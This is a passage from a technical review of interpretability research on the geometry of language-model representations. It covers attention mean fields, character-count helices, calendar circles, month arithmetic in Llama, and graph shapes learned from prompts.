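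They made this substitution in every head of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, at 19 checkpoints each. Up to about step 100, it changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat, even though the models learned a great deal in that period and their loss fell by more than three nats. The substitution's effect on the loss began to grow around step 128, after about 270 million tokens, and rose sharply until about step 2,000.

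Pythia models form induction heads between steps 1,000 and 2,000. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which lets the model continue a sequence it has seen only once. A substitute that ignores word order can't reproduce this behavior. In the 160-million-parameter model, the heads that departed most from the mean field at this stage also tended to become induction heads. The gap appeared after the same amount of text in all three sizes. OLMo-2-7B, from another model family, also had a gap of only 0.003 nats at its earliest published checkpoint, after 630 million tokens.

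The substitution applied only when the current token was one of the 1,000 most frequent types. With 4,000 types, which cover 80% of positions, the early result was the same.

This experiment agrees with the closed-form weights that Im and colleagues derived, in which early attention is nearly uniform. A head's attention per occurrence varies across types by a factor of only about 1.5 at the start of training and more than 20 by the end. If W were constant, P_st would be the average share of the text up to and including s that consists of t. The mean field would then be a table of counts, much like a co-occurrence matrix with a long window.

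The abstract describes the early model as indistinguishable from its "corpus mean field", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The substitute contains the actual tokens of each context, so the result shows that models early in training predict from the words in the context without using their order. A fixed average for the whole corpus, like the one in the rollout, would give the same prediction after every occurrence of "the".

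Later in training, the loss with averaged attention stops improving. Between 10 and 100 billion tokens, it stays between 4.93 and 5.45 nats for the two larger Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B, while the models' real losses fall to between 2.41 and 2.85. Adler and colleagues suggest that the statistics of the text set this limit. They may be right, but a network that has adapted to precise attention will perform worse when that attention is replaced with an average. A network trained with averaged attention from the beginning might reach a lower loss.

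The mean field can predict centroids well even if it fails here. GPT-2's score of 0.907 comes from the finished model, which depends heavily on context-specific attention. The average month vectors could form a circle that follows simple statistics even if most of the model's predictions do not.

### Whether co-occurrence can explain geometry that changes

Adler and colleagues argue that an account of evolving geometry "cannot be based solely on model-independent statistics such as co-occurrence". This challenges the claim by Karkada and colleagues that the geometry is largely independent of architecture.

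The best evidence for the challenge is that co-occurrence did worse than the mean field in every model. But the test used only one table, made from raw counts within five words on either side, for every head in every layer. Real heads attend only backwards, some to the previous token and others across hundreds of tokens. A set of tables for different distances and directions would be just as independent of the model and might do much better. M* also corrects for word frequency in a way the tested table does not.

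The theory of word embeddings predicts the inner products within a group of related words, which the experiment also did not test. Adler and colleagues used counts as attention weights inside a network that kept its trained embeddings, value maps and MLPs. They also took the total attention for the tracked types from the measured mean field. Their score is an average across 1,000 very common types, many of them function words such as "the" and "of", and the months could follow M* closely even if those words do not.

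Adler and colleagues report that the mean field is strongly correlated with co-occurrence, and they suggest this as a reason why co-occurrence seems to shape geometry in real models. The definitions make a connection likely, since P_st equals W_st times the average number of times that t occurs in the text up to s, and that average depends only on the text.

When Adler and colleagues measured attention on books published before 1919 and used it to predict centroids for web pages, the mean cosine fell from 0.910 to 0.826 in GPT-2 and from 0.830 to 0.743 in Gemma. Each model's weights stayed the same, so the drop comes from the change of text. They describe the method as generalizing strongly because these scores still exceed the baselines for tokens without any text (0.799 and 0.686). But the mean field loses about three quarters of its advantage over that baseline in GPT-2, and 60% in Gemma.

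The evidence therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that one simple co-occurrence table can't substitute for a trained network's attention. Whether a richer set of text statistics could is an open question. The trained weights depend on the training text, but also on the architecture, the random starting weights and the training procedure.

The two approaches also explain different things. Karkada and colleagues derive a circle from counts, whereas the rollout takes the input embeddings, the value maps, the MLPs and P itself from a trained model. If the months already lie on a circle in the embeddings, the rollout can show whether the layers preserve it, but it can't explain why training put it there.

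Karkada and colleagues propose dividing research on how models work into two programmes, one to predict how geometry arises during training and the other to describe how the parts of a trained model work together. The rollout belongs to the second but could help the first, because a theory of average geometry might need to predict only one table of average attention per head, instead of the attention in every possible context. The theory would also need the value maps and the MLPs, and nobody has formulas for any of these in a fully trained model.

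### What the averages leave out

Token type explains less of the variation between vectors in deeper layers. In GPT-2, with all coordinates weighted equally, differences between types account for about 90% of the variance at the input and about 25% just before the last layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the share falls from about 85% after the first layer to about 15% in the deep layers. So the centroids describe a small part of the geometry near the output, even when the rollout predicts them accurately.

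The centroid for "May" also mixes different uses of the word. These models distinguish capital letters, which separates most uses of the verb, but surnames and verbs at the start of a sentence still share a type with the month. The rollout therefore can't show the most important change for this word, the layer-by-layer correction that Karkada and colleagues observed in Gemma 2 2B.

Adler and colleagues divide the difference between a head's real output and its context-based average into two parts:

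Σ_t (A_t − Â_t) v_t + Σ_t Â_t (v_t − μ_t)

Â_t is the predicted attention to type t, and μ_t is the average vector that the head takes from that type. The first sum is nonzero when the head attends to unusual tokens, and the second is nonzero when the tokens have acquired unusual content. Induction heads in GPT-2 depart from the average mainly through the first sum. Heads that copy names depart mainly through the second, because the vectors they move already contain information from elsewhere in the sentence.

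Some well-known heads barely depart from the mean field. Heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token are easy to predict because their attention depends only on token type. Previous-token heads also stay close to the mean field once their outputs are averaged over contexts, because the average is a table of which tokens follow which. Induction heads need the output of previous-token heads, so a single computation can combine a step that corpus statistics predict well with one that they don't.

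Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, found a similar contrast without averaging over token types. Yoo approximated each layer's effect on a token with a map that uses only that token's current vector. The approximation pointed in almost the same direction as the real change, both in transformers and in Mamba. Where it fitted worst, using it usually changed the model's predictions most. The average rank correlation between approximation error and change in predictions was 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Some correlation is expected, since larger errors generally change predictions more. The current vector already contains information from the context, so Yoo's result doesn't show that token type determines most of the change.

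An average over token types can completely miss a shape, as it does for five early heads in GPT-2. Their outputs for the same token type differ almost entirely because of the token's position in the text, and they follow a smooth curve in about two dimensions as the position advances. Three of the heads produce this curve by changing how much attention they give to the start marker depending on the position.

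GPT-2's built-in position vectors already form such a curve, but Adler and colleagues found that the heads write theirs mostly in new directions. Removing the new curve from these heads' outputs raised the loss by 0.0117 nats, compared with 0.0003 for removing the same directions from the layer's other heads. The increase was largest for predicting numbers. Counts of word pairs can't predict this curve, because position is not a word. The centroids don't contain it either, because averaging over all the positions where a type occurs reduces the curve to a single point.

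## Curves that the network computes: character counts and calendar arithmetic

The position curve in GPT-2 shows that a network can order its vectors by a quantity that the text never names. GPT-2 has built-in vectors for position, but a network needs several layers to compute other quantities from many tokens before any vector can depend on them. M* has no row for such a quantity, so these cases are a hard test for any theory that starts from word counts.

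### The length of a line

Emails, source code and scanned articles often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a model has to compute how many characters the current line already holds, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit. The input contains none of this directly, because it is a list of token numbers, and a token can stand for one character or more than a dozen.

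In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku places the breaks correctly with high probability. In one example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. Haiku predicts a line break if the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but continues the line if the next word is "tin".

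For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the layer-2 vectors of all tokens at which the line had reached that length. The averages lie on a twisted curve, which looks like a helix in the first three principal components. Six components capture 95% of the variance among the averages. Although the curve is not straight, a linear formula recovers the count very well, with an R² of 0.985 as early as layer 1.

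Two experiments show that Haiku uses this curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count. This changed whether Haiku broke the line, even though they made the replacement only in three early layers, at the last two tokens and within the six dimensions.

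*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar helix in layer 5 of an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, where three components capture 96.8% of the variance among the averages. Removing those three components made the model misplace its line breaks by much more, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

### How several heads make one curve

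Haiku's token embeddings already encode the length of each token. Tokens of 1 to 14 characters lie roughly on a circle, ordered by length, with a ripple in the third dimension. To compute the length of a line, the network has to add up the lengths of all the tokens since the last line break. But an attention head computes an average, which is the same for two four-letter tokens as for ten.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way around this. Suppose that a head gives each token on the line an attention of 0.05 and gives the rest to the preceding line break. If the line break contributes nothing and every other token contributes its length in characters, the head's output is 0.05 times the total number of characters. For example, six tokens totaling 27 characters give an output of 1.35. This works for lines of up to 20 tokens, because 20 tokens use up all the attention.

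The real heads do something similar but less exact. One head in the first layer attends to the line break for about four tokens, and while it does, it pushes the vector towards counts of 5 to 20 and away from counts of 30 to 80. Once it no longer attends to the line break, about eight tokens have gone by, so it pushes towards a count of 40. It lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long. Other heads switch at different distances.

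The output of each of these first-layer heads lies almost on a straight line, and the curve comes from their sum. For example, suppose one head's output grows from 0 to 1 in the x-direction over the first 20 characters and then stays at 1, while a second head's output grows from 0 to 1 in the y-direction over the next 20. Their sum moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then turns and moves to (1, 1). Adding more heads with overlapping ranges produces more turns and makes them gentler.

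Five heads in the first layer estimate the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads refine the first layer's estimate. Attention affects the count about four times as much as the MLPs do, so Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this part of the analysis.

In listings of changes to source code, "@@" marks a place where a new count might sensibly start. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the "@@", and Haiku no longer predicted the break. Most of 180 other character pairs had a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mostly separators or pairs found in code. Where the model starts counting a line's characters therefore seems to depend on conventions in the training text.

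### Rotating the count to meet the line width

The vectors at line breaks contain a second curve, for the width of the line that has just ended. To detect that a line is nearly full, the network has to compare a position on the first curve with a position on the second.

A simplified version uses a single circle, with a count of i characters at an angle of 2i degrees and a line width of k characters at 2k degrees. Their inner product is cos(2(k − i)°), which is largest when the line is full. A head that rotates the count by 10 degrees gets cos(2(k − i − 5)°), which is largest when five characters remain. With the same rotation, the peak falls at 35 characters in a 40-character line and at 75 in an 80-character line. If the two numbers lay on straight lines, a head could only compute something like i × k, which keeps growing with i and so has no peak where the line is nearly full.

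Gurnee and colleagues found heads that make such a rotation. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths line up best when the count equals the width, but only weakly, with cosines of at most about 0.25. After passing through the query and key weights of one of these heads, which determine its attention, the directions line up almost perfectly (cosines near 1) where the count is slightly smaller than the width. The head then attends to the line break when the current line is almost full.

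One head can't measure the remaining space precisely, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different rotation. Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but their sum is a curve in two dimensions that separates all the values evenly. Those two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in the representation of the number of characters remaining.

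Near the output, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary drawn from average vectors in three dimensions distinguished line breaks from other tokens fairly well (AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

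### Why the curve ripples

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a rippled curve in a few dimensions is the best compromise for representing 150 character counts. Giving each count its own dimension would use much of the residual stream, while putting them on one straight line would require very long vectors to keep neighbouring counts apart.

Their argument starts from a table of desired similarities, in which each count is similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all other counts. To avoid end points, they put the counts on a circle, which makes the table circulant. As with the months in word embeddings, the best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps the strongest Fourier modes.

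If the desired similarity has a very narrow peak, all the waves start with almost equal strength. Keeping the constant and the first two pairs gives two points at an angle θ round the circle the similarity

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This is 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 72 degrees, −0.25 at about 105 degrees, 0 again at 144 degrees and 0.2 at 180 degrees. The measured similarities between Haiku's count vectors also fall below zero and then rise again. The researchers call this pattern ringing, and it is how the ripples appear in a table of similarities.

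For the theory of word embeddings, Karkada and colleagues built their table from counts in Wikipedia, whereas Gurnee and colleagues chose theirs because it would be useful for the task. Ripples alone therefore can't show which kind of explanation is correct. They also appear in a simulation that uses no eigenvectors, in which 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attract their six nearest neighbours on each side and repel the rest.

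The heads that compare count and width must use a single matrix to slide the curve along itself, but in general no such matrix exists for the simulated curve. One always exists for a curve made of sines and cosines, and it rotates each wave by its own angle. Haiku's curve is close to this form, since Fourier modes explain at most 10 percentage points less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

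Translation symmetry holds only approximately for the real curve, because directions that respond to larger counts respond to a wider range of them. The curve's shape also changes between the first layer and the fourth. The similarity between counts becomes more sharply peaked and the ringing becomes stronger, so the faster waves must be gaining strength relative to the slower ones. A single table of similarities could therefore fit at most one of these layers exactly.

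### Circles of weekdays and months

Months do have rows in M*, and the theory of static word embeddings derives their circle. But a network might still calculate with a circle that began as a by-product of word counts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

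They first searched for circles automatically. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that rewrites a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large collection. The researchers grouped similar directions and looked at the vectors that each group could reconstruct. In layer 7 of GPT-2, this revealed circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, and in Mistral 7B it revealed circles for weekdays and months. They then counted correct answers to the calendar questions:

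| Model | Weekdays (49 questions) | Months (144 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would give about 7 and 12. GPT-2 has both circles but can't do the arithmetic, so the circles don't depend on that ability.

In the two larger models, the circle does affect the answer. Engels and colleagues took the vector at the weekday in the question and moved it to another day's place on the circle. They replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the last token.

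They also reported that "very early on Monday" moves Monday's vector towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) disputes that reading. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shift the weekday vectors in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" cause shifts of a similar size. Moving a vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size outside the plane moved it by one to two hours.

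Gupta and colleagues also measured the circle in ordinary text. They took thousands of 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday, and made seven versions of each, one ending in each day. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven vectors together. Removing this common shift reduced the scatter among vectors for the same day from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius. This suggests that context leaves the arrangement of the days largely intact, and it is stronger evidence than a single prompt template can give.

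When a sentence mentions two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector at the full stop stays in the direction of one of them and moves towards the centre as their stated frequencies become more equal. A belief state that is linear in the probabilities would instead lie on the straight line between the two days. But the sentence describes a flight that leaves on different days, so it may not be a good test of how the model represents uncertainty about a single day.

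### Llama adds months in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama-3.1-8B adds six months to August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for an ordinary sum, then converts 14 to February. It doesn't rotate August by half a turn, which would be the obvious method on a circle.

They located the steps by searching for small subspaces that they could swap between questions. For example, moving the starting-month subspace from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December, because it replaces only the starting month. At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, these swaps worked more than 95% of the time for both the starting month and the number of months to add. After that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the subspace for the answer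 became available. The same change happened in the same layer for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

There is no calendar circle at that point. The circle for the starting month is present at the month's own token throughout the network, but at the last token the researchers couldn't reliably find one for the answer until layers 22 to 25. In layer 18 the sum lies on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. Both 2 and 14 stand for February, but they have different places on most of these circles:

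| Circle | Position of 2 | Position of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar (period 12) | 60° | 60° |
| Period 10 | 72° | 144° |
| Period 5 | 144° | 288° |
| Period 2 | even | even |

Swaps between tasks confirm that these are ordinary numbers. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from a month question into a plain addition, the model output the expected number in more than 60% of cases (including some in which it added an extra 100) and never output a month. Copying the sum of 6 + 8 into a month question made it answer "February". Even for month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied sum was correct in 63% of cases, so its wrong answers to these questions arise when it converts the sum to a month.

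Just 28 of the MLP's units do most of the addition. Removing them lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other units in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 units form one group per period, and each group writes to the circle with that period.

These findings are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the vector at the month's own token. The rest of the network uses the circle at that token to identify which month the question mentions, but the addition happens elsewhere and in a different form.

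Todd and colleagues trained Llama only to make such shapes more regular, without showing it correct answers. For month arithmetic, they trained the representations of the starting month and the number to add toward ideal circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. Accuracy on sums up to 96 rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about the same as with ordinary training on the answers. For line breaks, regularizing the helix reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 for ordinary training. But copying only the improved shapes back into the original model raised month accuracy to just 37.3% and reduced the line-break error to just 12.9 characters, so the training had evidently also changed something outside the circles and helix.

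### Discs, tori and circles in small networks

Researchers can follow the shape through every layer of small networks trained only on addition. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained networks to add two numbers modulo 59. Each number has a learned embedding, and for each wave the network uses, the numbers lie on a circle. They examined what happens when the network combines two points on that circle.

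Let the two numbers be at angles u and v. If the network keeps the two points separate, it has four coordinates, (cos u, sin u, cos v, sin v), and the possible pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. If it adds the points, it has two coordinates, (cos u + cos v, sin u + sin v), and the pairs fill a disc. The sum points in the direction (u + v)/2 or the opposite direction, and its length is 2 |cos((u − v)/2)|.

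For example, August is at 240 degrees and a step of six months is at 180 degrees. The sum of their vectors points to 210 degrees and has a length of 1.73. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, or 60 degrees, which is the position of February. So the disc contains the answer, but the network has to double the angle and remove the differences in length. No linear map can do both, because the coordinates of the answer involve products, such as those in cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v.

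Each unit in the first layer receives an input close to cos(u + a) + cos(v + b), where a and b are constants specific to that unit. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about how these constants vary across units, that the units together form a disc if a and b are equal in each unit and a torus if they are independent.

They then trained 100 networks for each design and depth, with one, two or three layers, and classified the shapes with a method that counts holes. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed cavity.

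| Design | First layer | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the two embeddings | mostly discs | discs or circles |
| Transformer with fixed, equal attention | mostly discs | discs or circles |
| Transformer with learned attention | mostly discs | discs or circles, with slightly fewer discs |
| Places the two embeddings side by side | tori | circles |

Some networks appeared to have a disc even at the output. In the cases the researchers checked by hand, the shape was really a ring with a hole too small for the method to detect.

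The results for the two transformers, one with learned attention and one with fixed attention, were nearly identical. According to the new study, both first form a disc, which later layers turn into a circle. Attention therefore mainly brings the two numbers together, and the nonlinear layers supply the products. Zhong and colleagues had earlier concluded that learned attention produces the circle directly, whereas fixed attention produces a disc.

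Llama's MLP can form products more easily because each unit multiplies two linear functions of its input. In about 17 of the 28 addition units, one function reads the starting month, day or hour and the other reads the number to add.

### Counting contexts instead of words

M* can predict only one of these shapes directly, but a computed quantity may still have symmetric statistics if we count contexts instead of words. The table lists a candidate statistic for each case. The studies calculated only the pair counts of calendar words, so most of the last column is inference.

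| Shape | What the layers do | Statistic with a suitable symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Character count | Make a new curve from token lengths and line breaks, then rescale its waves | How often a line ends at each count and width |
| Characters remaining | Combine the curves for count and width | The same table, by the difference between width and count |
| Weekday or month at its own token | Largely keep the circle | Pair counts of the words |
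| Sum of months in layer 18 | Combine two inputs into circles with new periods | Statistics of written numbers, for the periods |
| Answer month in layers 22 to 25 | Make a new circle from the sum | Pair counts of the months, if the unembedding vectors follow them |
| Addition modulo 59 | Combine two circles into a disc or torus, then make a new circle | Joint counts of both inputs and the answer |

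Line breaks show how such a statistic could work. Suppose the next word, with its space, is equally likely to take up any number of characters from 1 to 10. The probability of a line break is then 1 if no characters remain on the line, 0.5 if five remain and 0 if ten or more remain. It is 0.5 both after 35 characters of a 40-character line and after 75 characters of an 80-character line, because five remain in each case.

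We can put them in a table with one row per count and one column per line width. If all widths are equally common, the similarity of two rows depends only on the gap between their counts, except near the ends of the range. The cosine is 0.72 at a gap of two characters, 0.34 at five and 0 at ten or more. Gurnee and colleagues assumed this pattern, in which each count is similar to its neighbours and unrelated to the rest. So the similarities that produce the ripples could in principle come from the text.

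The table doesn't explain why Haiku represents large counts less precisely, since rows for long lines are as distinct as rows for short ones. Errors may build up as the heads add more tokens, or long lines may be rarer in the training text, which would also break the symmetry. Todd and colleagues suggest that the geometry is most distorted for values that a model has rarely seen. One could test the table on the Pythia models, whose training text is public. Even the smallest of them learns to predict line breaks, according to earlier work that Gurnee and colleagues cite.

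In addition modulo 59, every pair of inputs is equally common, and each answer is equally likely after any first number, so the pair counts contain no structure. The joint counts of three numbers, however, have a symmetry, because raising one input and the answer by 1 turns a correct sum into another correct sum. This favours Fourier modes but doesn't select one. Multiplying all three numbers by the same nonzero number also preserves correct sums, and because 59 is prime, this makes all 29 possible frequencies equivalent in the data. Four networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues plotted had circles with frequencies of 17, 21, 22 and 27. The statistics can predict a circle, but not the order of the numbers round it.

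The periods for months in layer 18 have a plausible source in text, because Fu and colleagues found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in how often each number occurs. But one would not expect these periods in a calendar question from the pair counts of the months themselves.

Counting contexts also requires a rule for which contexts to put in the same row. Under the theory of belief states, contexts with the same probable continuations are grouped together. This rule would group lines by characters, not tokens, because the number of characters determines where the line breaks. But it gives little reason to separate "one month after January" from "six months after August", since the answer to both is February. Llama nonetheless represents the first as 2 and the second as 14 in layer 18, because its calculation includes ordinary addition. A model that rotated the months around a calendar circle could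 give the same answers without making that distinction.

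## Graph-shaped representations learned from a prompt or from training

A trained network's vectors can take on a shape that no training text contains, even though its weights are fixed. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, showed this with a graph (a set of points, some pairs of which are connected by edges) that existed only in the prompt. They are a different group from the Park and colleagues who studied "bird" and "animal". Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found something similar when networks learned a graph's edges during training. In both studies only neighbours appear side by side, yet the vectors reflect the whole graph.

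### Sixteen words on an invented grid

Park and colleagues placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They generated a random walk in which each step moves to a random neighbour above, below or beside the current word. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the sequence of up to about 1,400 visited words, averaged each word's residual-stream vectors over the last 50 tokens, and applied PCA to the averages.

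As the prompt grew, the first two components in layer 26 of 32 came to look like the grid. A ring of 10 words and a honeycomb of 30 gave similar results, although the prompt for the ring listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, presumably because both are fruits, but by layer 26 they were nearly opposite each other, matching their positions on the ring. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast in Gemma 2 27B, where layer 2 looked the same after 64 tokens as after 1,024, but the representations in layers 22 and 44 rearranged.

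M* can't predict any of this, because the positions are random and the training text contains no information about them. Another prompt can put the same words on a different grid. The relevant counts now come from the prompt. A long random walk crosses every edge about equally often, so a table of how often each pair of words appears side by side is roughly proportional to the grid's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair.

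Park and colleagues measured the match with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the vectors of words that are neighbours in the graph. This energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting valid next words. They prove that if the vectors have the lowest possible energy for a given amount of spread, their principal components are the smoothest patterns on the graph. The measured components matched those patterns with cosines of about 0.95 for the grid, 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for the honeycomb, though for the ring they used a layer where the ring was visible. The theorem doesn't explain why a network would lower the energy.

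### Shuffled weekdays

The model already represented the weekdays on a circle, so Park and colleagues used prompts based on a new ring that linked only days that aren't neighbours in the calendar. In layer 21, the first two principal components kept the calendar circle, and the third and fourth showed the new ring. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first but switched to the new order as the prompt grew.

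This picture could arise by accident for some new orders. The theory of word embeddings predicts a wave that completes two cycles a week, ranked behind the main circle. If the new ring moved forward three days at a time (Monday, Thursday, Sunday), that wave would already put the days in that order. However, the energy in the third and fourth components fell as the prompt grew, so the prompt must have contributed.

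A theory of these vectors therefore needs two tables, one from the training text and one from the prompt. It also needs a rule for how strongly each table affects the vectors, but nobody has proposed one.

### A ring of six words

A small ring shows how a table of neighbours can produce a global shape. Suppose that the order is apple, bird, car, egg, milk, sun, and then apple again. The adjacency matrix is

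| | apple | bird | car | egg | milk | sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bird | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| egg | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| milk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| sun | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The matrix is circulant, so its eigenvectors are Fourier modes. A wave with k cycles round the ring has the eigenvalue 2 cos(60k°):

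| Cycles (k) | Values at the six words | Eigenvalue | Effect of adding the neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | × 2 |
| 1 | 1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½ | 1 | × 1.5 |
| 1 | 0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87 | 1 | × 1.5 |
| 2 | 1, −½, −½, 1, −½, −½ | −1 | × 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0.87, −0.87, 0, 0.87, −0.87 | −1 | × 0.5 |
| 3 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | −2 | × 0 |

The two waves with one cycle give apple the coordinates (1, 0), bird (½, 0.87), car (−½, 0.87) and so on, which are the corners of a regular hexagon. The matrix has a 0 for both the apple-car and apple-egg pairs, but on the hexagon car is closer to apple than egg is, because egg is at the opposite corner.

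If each word instead has a random vector with thousands of coordinates, the vectors are nearly perpendicular, so all the words are about equally far apart. After centring, the hexagon accounts for 40% of the variance, since it consists of two of the five remaining waves. Adding the average of its two neighbours' vectors to each word's vector multiplies each wave by 1 plus half its eigenvalue, as in the last column, and raises the hexagon's share to 90%. A second round raises it to 99%.

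If the original vectors have length 1, the inner product after one round is 1 for neighbours, ¼ for words two steps apart and 0 for opposite words. Apple and car become similar because both now contain part of bird's vector. The energy, as a fraction of the sum of squared distances between all pairs, falls from 0.40 to 0.20, compared with 0.17 for a perfect hexagon.

This works only if each word keeps its own vector. If the average replaced that vector, the alternating wave in the last row would stay at full size and carry half the variance, while the hexagon would carry a quarter. In a transformer, the residual connection keeps the word's own vector.

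### Copying and neighbour averaging

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that Llama can predict valid next words by copying from earlier in the prompt, without needing a map of the grid. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in a random walk is a neighbour of "apple", so it is a valid prediction when "apple" appears again. Induction heads do this copying with the help of previous-token heads.

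Arditi switched off the heads of each kind that fitted the description best and measured the probability that the model gave to valid next words:

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid words |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 other heads, chosen at random | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
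| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Removing the 32 previous-token heads destroyed the grid, but removing the 32 induction heads did not. This fits the idea that the grid is a by-product of averaging. A previous-token head mixes each word with the neighbour that came before it, so a word's average vector contains the average of its neighbours. Random vectors for the 16 words also formed a clear grid after one round of this averaging.

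Park and colleagues rejected copying as an explanation because accuracy rose first slowly and then quickly, unlike the curve for a model that copies perfectly after seeing a word once or twice. But real induction heads may need more repetitions, so the comparison rules out only perfect copying.

As Arditi acknowledges, previous-token heads work from the beginning of the prompt, while the grid appears only after many tokens. Noise in the averages can't fully explain the delay, because the averaging window in the original study stops growing at 50 tokens, so something else must build up as the prompt gets longer.

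### A proof that takes the attention as given

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer an explanation in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, using a simplified deep transformer. Each position divides its attention among earlier copies of the same word, that word's neighbours on the graph, all words, and the first token. These four kinds of attention account for more than 70% of the attention connections they measured in real models.

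As the prompt grows, a position sees more copies of each word, and its vector approaches one that depends only on the current word. Each further layer averages these word vectors over the graph again. In the six-word ring, suppose half of the attention goes to the word itself and half to its neighbours. Each layer then multiplies the hexagon by 0.75 and the two-cycle waves by 0.25, which triples the hexagon's strength relative to those waves. Yang and colleagues prove that, with enough text and enough layers, only the slowest waves remain.

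The theorem also explains why the energy doesn't fall to zero, since the hexagon itself has some energy. In Llama's grid, the outer words lie too close together, which the theory attributes to attention weighting words by how often the walk visits them. When Yang and colleagues replaced 1% of the walk's steps with jumps to a random word, Llama's predictions eventually contained no invalid steps, as expected if averaging removes rapid variation.

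The proof allows MLPs between the attention layers only if they meet a demanding condition. An MLP may strengthen or weaken the faster waves within limits, but it must not create them from a pure slow wave. The ReLU in the earlier example of twelve months violates this condition because it creates faster waves from a pure slow one.

### Whether the model uses the grid

A grid that is a by-product of averaging could still affect the predictions. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed three dimensions that contained most of the grid. The probability assigned to valid words fell from 89% to 70%, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. Switching off the top 32 copying heads instead reduced the probability to 28%, and doing both reduced it to 20%, close to the chance level of 19%. Ransome concludes that the geometry is part of how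 the heads contribute to the predictions. But those three dimensions also help distinguish the words from one another, so removing them could disrupt copying even if the network never used the grid's layout.

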